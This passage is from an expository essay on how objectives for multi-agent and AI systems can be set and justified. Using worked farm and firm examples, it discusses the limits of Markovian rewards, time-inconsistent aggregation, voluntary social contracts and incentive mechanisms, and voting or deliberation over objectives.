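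Taking turns can be such a task. Suppose a board decides each day whether farm A or farm B pumps first, and the state records only whether the date is odd or even. The board may give either farm the odd days, as long as the other gets the even days. Let *V*(AB) be the value of giving farm A the odd days and farm B the even days, and define the other three values in the same way. A policy's value is what it earns on odd days plus what it earns on even days, so

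*V*(AB) + *V*(BA) = *V*(AA) + *V*(BB).

If both ways of taking turns were better than both ways of favouring one farm, the left side would be larger than the right, which it is not. No reward can therefore express the task. Including in the state which farm pumped first yesterday solves the problem, because the board can then earn a reward each time a different farm goes first.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a general test. Some Markovian reward makes exactly the policies in a given set optimal if and only if the set contains all the policies, and only those, that pick from a fixed list of acceptable actions in each state. "Always go in the same direction" fails the test, because a policy that goes left in one place and right in another picks only from the lists but breaks the rule. Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability also fails if it is meant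 to be the only optimal policy. Likewise, no Markovian reward can make tossing a coin for a pump strictly better than giving the pump to one of the farms.

These results matter less if the designer will settle for one acceptable policy. A reward for giving farm A the odd days produces turn-taking, though it rules out the equally fair reverse order. Some of the counterexamples are also rather artificial. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that one requires a preference between two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. But when Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, they found some inexpressible sets in nearly every setting. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable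 reward or reports that none exists, so a designer can check before training.

### When agents discount the future differently

Even social welfare can depend on more than the current state. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example of a person torn between play and work, and its numbers also fit two farms. Every morning the physical situation is the same, and the board can either pump water, which gives farm A 0.5, or repair the dam, which gives farm C 0.3. Farm A values each day half as much as the day before, and farm C values it 0.9 times as much.

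| Plan | Value to farm A | Value to farm C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Repair every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Pump once, then repair every day | 0.50 | 2.70 | **3.20** |
| Pump twice, then repair every day | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to pump today and repair from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the table is the same, so the board pumps again and puts off the repairs. It ends up pumping every day, which is the worst of the four plans by the board's own standard.

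Pitis proves that the problem is general. He assumes the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem, which require the governance to maximise a weighted sum, and also assumes that nobody's preferences about tomorrow change overnight. Suppose a change to tomorrow's plan alters the farms' values, measured tomorrow, by *d*_A and *d*_C. With equal weights, the board's total changes by 0.5*d*_A + 0.9*d*_C when measured today and by *d*_A + *d*_C when measured tomorrow. Some changes raise one total and lower the other, so the board will sometimes reverse its decision. This can't happen if the agents share a discount rate. Pitis says earlier work on combining objectives assumed a shared rate without justification.

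His solution is to let the weights depend on the past. Each day, the board multiplies each farm's weight by that farm's discount factor. After one day of pumping, the weights are 0.5 and 0.9. Repairing from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while pumping once more before repairing is worth 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the board keeps to its plan. This adds only one number per agent to the state, much less than a full history. Without those numbers, no utility over the physical states can lead the board to pump on the first day and repair on the second.

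The solution makes the board consistent, but farm A's owner has reason to object. After ten days, the farm's weight relative to farm C's is about 0.3% of what it was at the start, although its owner wants water as much as ever. Pitis acknowledges that under perfect consistency the first day's preferences determine every later choice. He suggests letting their influence fade, with a setting between 0 and 1 that determines how much weight past preferences keep. In a variant of the original example, a preference for play gradually changes into a preference for playing once every ten days. With the setting at 0.95, the agent plays once, works for 23 days and then plays every ten days. Measured by the first day's preferences, that plan is worth 3.163, compared with 3.200 if those preferences always determine the plan and 2.635 if past preferences have no weight.

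In this example, then, also counting the preferences held on later days makes the outcome only slightly worse by the preferences held on the first day. But farm A's owner might ask on the eleventh day why the board should measure the loss by first-day preferences.

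## What the agents would accept, and who sets the objective

Farm A's owner could also ask why the board may choose the weights at all. A possible answer is that every farm would have agreed to the scheme beforehand, because each does at least as well with it as without it. This argument from consent depends on what the agents would accept, so it does not need a theory of what is good for them.

### A scheme that every agent prefers to none

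Davoust and Rovatsos (2020), in *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games*, ask which moral objectives such a scheme can reach. They treat an objective as a function *f* that gives each list of payoffs a moral value, so the sum, the product and the minimum all qualify, but the water level does not. A social contract, in their sense, leaves the agents' actions alone and changes the payoffs through rewards and fines. It must meet three conditions:

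- **Effective deterrent.** In the new game, the agents choose actions whose payoffs have the same moral value as the best outcome of the original game.
- **No deficit.** For every combination of actions, the new payoffs add up to no more than the old ones. The contract can move payoff between agents or destroy it, but cannot create any.
- **Individual rationality.** Every agent expects at least as much from the new game as from the old one.

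The third condition requires a forecast of what would happen without the contract. Davoust and Rovatsos assume that the agents choose by a fixed procedure they all know, so each can work out its payoff in either game. They also assume that no agent plays a dominated action, one that does worse than some other action whatever the other agents do.

Their first theorem is that every game has a suitable contract if the objective is the total payoff, or anything that rises with the total. The proof constructs a contract that gives each agent the payoff it would have got without one, plus an equal share of the surplus, which is the largest possible total minus the total without a contract. The contract divides the total of every other outcome in the same proportions.

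In the prisoner's dilemma below, both agents would defect and get 1 each. Cooperation raises the total from 2 to 6, so the surplus is 4 and each agent gets 1 + 2 = 3. Each cell shows the payoffs before and after the contract.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 → 3, 3 | 0, 4 → 2, 2 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 4, 0 → 2, 2 | 1, 1 → 1, 1 |

Cooperating now yields 3 units, compared with 2 for defecting, if the other agent cooperates, and 2 compared with 1 if the other agent defects. In effect, a lone defector gives half of its 4 units to the agent it exploited. The agents fund the scheme themselves, whereas an outsider who could only offer rewards would have to spend money to get them to cooperate.

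### A gap in the proof

This construction does not always make the best action dominant, contrary to the claim in the proof. Suppose two firms each choose between a new data standard and an old one. They get 5 each if both use the new standard, 4 each if both use the old one, and nothing if they differ. Without a contract, both would stay with the old standard.

The surplus is 10 − 8 = 2, so the contract gives each firm 4 + 1 = 5 when both use the new standard. It splits the other totals equally, giving each firm 4 when both use the old standard and 0 when they differ. These are the original payoffs, so the old standard is still the best reply to the old standard, and firms that follow a fixed procedure will choose it again.

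A fine repairs the theorem. Suppose the contract takes 5 units from any firm that uses the old standard and destroys them.

| | Firm 2 uses new | Firm 2 uses old |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses new** | 5, 5 | 0, −5 |
| **Firm 1 uses old** | −5, 0 | −1, −1 |

The new standard is now better for each firm whatever the other does. Both adopt it and get 5, so neither pays the fine. The contract could also give each firm's fine to the other firm. A firm alone on the new standard would then get 5, and two firms on the old standard would pay each other and keep 4 each. The new standard would still be dominant, and the fines would not reduce the firms' total payoff in any outcome. Because the fine depends only on the agent's own choice, a large enough one can make the chosen action dominant in any game with finitely many actions.

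Both versions require a firm that has earned nothing to pay 5. If no firm can go into debt, a contract can at most make a firm indifferent between the standards when the other firm uses the old one. So the theorem is true, but in some games it depends on penalties that put an agent in debt.

### Objectives other than the total

The second theorem is that, for any objective that sometimes ranks a smaller total above a larger one, some games have no contract that meets all three conditions. Suppose an upstream farm alone decides whether to keep a river's water or share it. Keeping it gives the upstream farm 10 and the downstream farm 0, while sharing gives each 4. Maximin ranks sharing higher. But the upstream farm can get 10 without a contract, so it will not accept less, and since no outcome yields more than 10 in total, nothing is left for the downstream farm.

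The upstream farm could keep the water and pay 4 to the downstream farm. The payoffs would then be 6 and 4, which reaches the maximin value at no cost to the total. The upstream farm would still refuse, because it would lose 4. (The printed proof says that the new payoffs must have a smaller total than the old ones, which this example contradicts. Its conclusion holds anyway, because any different payoffs with no larger total leave somebody worse off.)

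Davoust and Rovatsos then consider a weak contract, which only has to improve the moral value of the outcome. They prove in their third theorem that such a contract exists whenever the agents would otherwise miss the largest total, provided that *f* is smooth and always rises when some agent gains. The contract moves the agents to the largest total and gives the surplus to the agents whose gains raise *f* most. The minimum isn't smooth where two agents are tied as worst off, but the contract can still raise it by making both better off.

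The fourth theorem shows how little this may achieve. Suppose the upstream farm has a third option, flushing its ditches, which earns it 10.1 and does 0.2 units of flood damage downstream. Without a contract, it would choose to flush. A contract can have it keep the water instead, which raises the total from 9.9 to 10 and leaves the downstream farm 0.1 better off. The lowest payoff rises from −0.2 to −0.1, while sharing would have raised it to 4. With the numbers closer together, the contract's improvement can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the improvement from sharing.

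Among objectives that depend only on payoffs, the total payoff has an advantage because it is the only kind that a voluntary scheme can always achieve in full.

### How much the agreement proves

The theorems assume transferable utility, meaning that one agent can hand payoff to another without loss, much like money. If the farms' utilities were like that, farm A could answer farm C's complaint about moving from *s*2 to *s*1 by paying farm C 3 units. The farms would then have 9, 7 and 4 instead of the 8, 6 and 3 they have in *s*2, and all three would agree to the move. If farm A doesn't pay, farm C loses 2 and has good reason to refuse. Many losses, such as a ruined harvest that drives a family off its land, are hard to compensate with any payment.

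The theorems also take the outcome without a contract as given. If that outcome is *s*1, total utility is already as large as possible, so no voluntary scheme can raise farm C's utility above 1. Davoust and Rovatsos do not ask how the agents reached their starting positions. If farm A gained its advantage by driving others off the river, its veto lets it keep that advantage.

A defender of consent can reply that every agreement needs some fallback, and that we should insist on a fair one. That seems right, but then much of the justification comes from the standard of fairness instead of from consent. If a coin toss decides which farm is upstream, each farm expects 5 before the toss, and both could accept a contract under which the upstream farm keeps the water and pays 5 to the other. The lowest payoff would then be 5, which is better than sharing the water achieves. The obstacle to maximin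 is therefore that the upstream farm knows where it is, and it is hard to see why its location should entitle it to a larger payoff.

Consent also doesn't determine how the agents split the surplus. In the prisoner's dilemma, payoffs of 5 and 1 for mutual cooperation would satisfy the conditions as well as 3 and 3 do. Davoust and Rovatsos suggest that the agents bargain, with each receiving its no-contract payoff if they fail to agree. Any initial inequality would then carry over into the bargaining.

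Agents may fail to agree even when everyone could gain. Suppose two firms can agree to split 10 units 7–3 or 3–7, and get nothing if they clash. If each expects to get its way, a contract would have to offer both firms 7, which is more than the 10 units available. Davoust and Rovatsos avoid this problem by assuming a procedure that everyone knows. They find this assumption more plausible for software agents, which could show each other their code, than for people.

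People outside the game have no veto. If the agents are two sellers and "cooperating" means keeping prices high, the contract in the table is a cartel. It makes both sellers better off and costs the scheme nothing, while their customers pay more.

Chopra and Singh describe a nurse who may not give a patient a controlled drug without a prescription and who loses a bonus for doing so. They argue that if the prohibition consists only of the lost bonus, a nurse who gives up the bonus has nothing left to explain. A defector under a social contract is in the same position. This matters little when firms are choosing a data standard, but much more when the forbidden action wrongs someone.

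### Spending the surplus on another objective

A newer result shows that voluntary schemes can serve aims other than welfare, although the first two theorems seem to favour welfare over its rivals. Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, study a regulator who taxes some agents and subsidises others, with payments that always sum to zero. The regulator may maximise any suitably curved function of the agents' choices, whether or not it is the sum of their payoffs. No agent may end up worse off than in a baseline, such as the equilibrium without regulation.

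The payments cancel out, so they don't change the agents' total payoff. If every agent gets at least its baseline payoff, that total must be at least the baseline total. Yan and colleagues prove that with three or more agents this is the only restriction. The regulator can choose the state it likes best among those that meet it, and can make that state an equilibrium that no other state improves on for everyone. Their proof assumes smooth payoffs, each of which curves downwards in the agent's own choice.

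The same reasoning about totals applies to the reservoir if the farms can pay each other. Suppose that without rules they over-pump, leaving the water at 10% and a total utility of 13. A board that cares only about the water can move them to *s*3, where the level is 60% and the total is still 13, but not to *s*4, where the total is only 10. A board that maximises the total would choose *s*1 and have 7 extra units to share out. Both schemes satisfy individual rationality, since they leave every farm at least as well off as over-pumping does. The first, though, raises the water level without making the farms any better off.

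With two agents, a further restriction is that at least one agent's choice must already be the best for the sum, given the other's. In equilibrium, agent 1 cannot gain by slightly changing its own choice. The two payoffs add up to the plain sum, so such a change affects agent 2 exactly as it affects the sum. The same holds with the agents reversed. If each agent could still raise the sum by changing its own choice, each could make a small change that helps the other while barely reducing its own payoff, and both would gain.

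Yan and colleagues also report what they call the agent priority paradox: giving one agent a much larger weight can leave nobody better off. We can see it in their own two-agent example, where the agents choose numbers *x*₁ and *x*₂ and have the payoffs

*f*₁ = −(*x*₁ − 4)² − *x*₂² + 2*x*₁*x*₂ and *f*₂ = −(*x*₂ − 4)² − 2*x*₁*x*₂.

| Regulator's objective | *x*₁, *x*₂ | Payoffs before payments | Total | Surplus |
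|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 4, 0 | 0, −16 | −16 | – |
| Plain sum | 4, 2 | 12, −20 | −8 | 8 |
| Weight of 2/3 on agent 1 | 5, 2 | 15, −24 | −9 | 7 |
| Weight of 3/4 on agent 2 | 1.17, 2 | −7.31, −8.69 | −16 | 0 |

In the last row, agent 2 has priority and earns far more than the −16 it gets without regulation. But it has to compensate agent 1 for a loss of 7.31, which brings it back to −16, so it gains nothing.

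The paradox arises because the weights apply to payoffs before the payments, and the payments then determine what each agent keeps. A regulator who wants to help agent 2 should maximise the unweighted sum and give agent 2 the whole surplus, which would leave it with −8. When payments are possible, concern for a particular agent justifies giving it more of the surplus, but doesn't justify maximising something other than the sum.

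### Choice by the designer or the principals

A range of objectives can satisfy individual rationality, so someone has to choose among them. If any assignment of numbers to states can serve as an objective, then whoever assigns the numbers has to answer the moral question. Kumar and colleagues note that choosing a particular welfare function also requires value judgements.

In most systems the designer makes those judgements, and some recent work helps designers see what follows from them. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) scores mechanisms by the publishers' welfare, the relevance of the AI's responses and the relevance of its attributions, then finds the best mechanism for every possible weighting of the three. As the publishers' welfare gets more weight, the best value of one design setting rises. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social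 Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that, if people's utilities are linear in a fixed set of features, a planner can calculate how a training method for an AI system affects each person's welfare, or set a limit on the harm to any individual or group and derive the training method that maximises total welfare within that limit. This approach has been tried on people's preferences about kidney allocation and food donations, among other things.

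Such maps make a designer's choice easier to criticise, since anyone can look up what a different weighting would have produced, but they do not show that the designer was entitled to choose. Few people would ask for that justification when every agent belongs to the designer. But a designer who sets the weights between publishers and readers is settling a dispute that involves other people.

Those parties could decide for themselves. When software agents act for principals, the principals might bargain over the objective, as Davoust and Rovatsos suggest, or commit resources for and against a proposal. *Resourced Authority* (2026) models the second approach for deciding whether an AI agent may operate at all. Authorisation requires support to reach a fixed threshold and exceed opposition by a fixed margin. With a threshold of 10 and a margin of 3, for example, support of 12 succeeds against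 opposition of 8 but fails against 10. The paper proves that many backers can outweigh a few wealthy ones, because authorisation depends on how many genuine backers there are and how strongly they feel, not on wealth alone.

This improves on letting the richest principal decide. But "not on wealth alone" still gives wealth some influence, and a yes-or-no decision about an agent does not determine what the agent should aim for. Letting principals choose also leaves out people who have a stake in a system but no agent in it, such as the patient whose transfer a nurse and a physician arrange.

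### Voting on rules: the Democratic AI experiment

In an early attempt to let people vote, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained a program to design a rule that people would vote for (*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022). Groups of four played an investment game for real money. In every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

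If the players receive 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and contribute everything, the fund comes to 25.6. Equal division gives each player 6.4, so the rich player does better to keep the 10 coins. Division in proportion to contributions gives the rich player 16 and the others 3.2 each, so the inequality remains.

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these virtual players. New groups of people played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted between the two.

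| Rival rule | Vote for the program's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for all | 66% |
| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 61% |
| Shares by the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 55% |
| Rule trained on simulated self-interested players | 57% |
| Division by trained human referees | 63% |

The winning rule resembled the third rival, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. When the initial inequality was greatest, it got only 47% against that rival, though the difference from an even split could be due to chance.

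Koster and colleagues say their approach relieves AI researchers of the burden of choosing an objective. It does relieve them of choosing between equality and reward for contribution, but Koster and colleagues still chose to maximise votes, which is itself an objective, and they chose who voted and between which rules. Each voter had also experienced the rules from only one position, as a rich player or a poor one, and so may have voted for the rule that paid them more.

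Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a majority could use the method against a minority. When players started with unequal amounts, the rule trained on self-interested players paid mainly the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. It still lost, because the rich player stopped contributing and everyone's earnings fell. The rich player was protected by having money to withhold, whereas a poor player outnumbered by three rich ones would have had little. Koster and colleagues suggest building protection for minorities into what the program maximises, but someone would have to choose that protection, so part of the burden of setting the objective would return.

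### Voting on objectives

*Position* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework called Social Environment Design, in which participants vote on objectives rather than rules. They choose what a policymaker should maximise, such as the sum, product or minimum of their utilities. The policymaker, which may be an AI system, then designs the rules of a simulated economy to maximise that objective, and the cycle repeats. The framework is meant to keep policymakers from pursuing their own goals, but its definition lets the policymaker's preferences count in the vote and even allows an objective that ignores the participants, such as an auctioneer's revenue.

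Zhang and colleagues illustrate their research agenda with a game, published without results, in which agents pick apples that never grow back once an area has been stripped. A policymaker taxes the harvest and shares out the proceeds equally. It maximises η times the total harvest plus 1 − η times the smallest individual harvest, where η is the agents' average selfishness on a scale from 0 to 1. This formula is a questionable stand-in for a vote, because a selfish agent that picks few apples would gain from more weight on the smallest harvest, but its selfishness increases the weight on the total.

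They rightly list how to combine conflicting preferences as an open problem. A vote on objectives is itself a choice among alternatives, so Arrow's theorem applies to it too. Suppose three farms must choose among three objectives, each of which adds up the farms' utilities but counts a different farm's utility twice. Each objective selects a different state.

| Farm counted twice | Farm A's utility | Farm B's utility | Farm C's utility |
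|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Farms A and C prefer the first objective to the second, A and B prefer the second to the third, and B and C prefer the third to the first. Majority voting on objectives therefore produces a cycle, just as voting on states does.

Restricting the ballot can prevent this. If the only question is how much weight to give the worst-off, and each voter likes options less the further they are from that voter's favourite, then the median voter's favourite beats every alternative. The economist Duncan Black proved this in 1948. Voters also have less reason to exaggerate when the median is used instead of the average. If three people want weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the third can raise the average from 0.5 to 0.6 by asking for 1, but the median stays at 0.5. Somebody must still decide to limit the ballot to this question.

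A vote may be unfair even when majority preferences do not form a cycle. In the reservoir example, farms A and B get most under the sum, less under the product and least under the minimum, while farm C's order is the reverse. The sum beats either rival by two votes to one, which leaves farm C with a utility of 1. The result would have been the same if the farms had voted directly on the states.

The case for voting on objectives is stronger when one objective will govern many different decisions. A farm that doesn't know whether it will be the worst-off next year has some reason to vote for protecting whoever is. Zhang and colleagues also point out that their framework doesn't require majority rule. Depending on the rule for combining votes, which they leave open, it could protect minorities more than Koster and colleagues' elections did.

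### Deliberation and limits on the objective-setter

A board could also ask the farms to discuss the objective before anyone votes. Farm C might persuade farm B that no farm should fall below a minimum, or all three might come up with an option that wasn't on the ballot. Chopra and Singh, who want stakeholders to negotiate a system's norms, expect them to try to advance their own agendas. They also treat the first set of norms as provisional. For example, a maker of driverless cars might listen to passengers' conversations and use them to target advertisements. This may not break any agreed norm, but it conflicts with the passengers' wish for privacy. Stakeholders who review outcomes can then add a norm.

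In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) extend collective choice to the whole development of an AI system. They observe that a small number of people now make most of the important decisions, and that a vote on the final objective would not affect many of these. They want public input on whether to build a system at all, what data to collect, who labels it, what kind of model to use and what training should reward. They count everyone affected as a stakeholder. Because few stakeholders are experts in machine learning, they expect most decisions to need deliberation or representatives, such as civil society organisations.

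They recognise that different groups may deserve different weight at different stages, and argue that those weights should also be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers. But someone must choose the council, and a vote on how to choose it needs a voting rule. Each way of deciding who sets the objective therefore requires an earlier decision about who gets to decide.

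In practice the series stops at some institution that people already accept, such as a court, a parliament or the statutes of an irrigation association. The choice need not be arbitrary, as long as those affected can challenge and change the institution. King distinguishes rules about what a design should respect, such as a rights charter, from rules about what counts as a valid change, such as a vote in the proper form. A water board might follow every procedure when it adopts the sum of utilities as its objective and still breach a charter that guarantees each farm a minimum. King's framework can detect such a breach and propose the smallest changes that would remove it, keeping the rules as close as possible to what their designers intended.

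A vote or a deliberation gives whoever sets the objective a better claim to decide than being able to write the code, but it doesn't make the decision right. If farms A and B outvote farm C under rules that all three accepted, farm C may have good reason to comply and still be correct that the board should have chosen *s*2.
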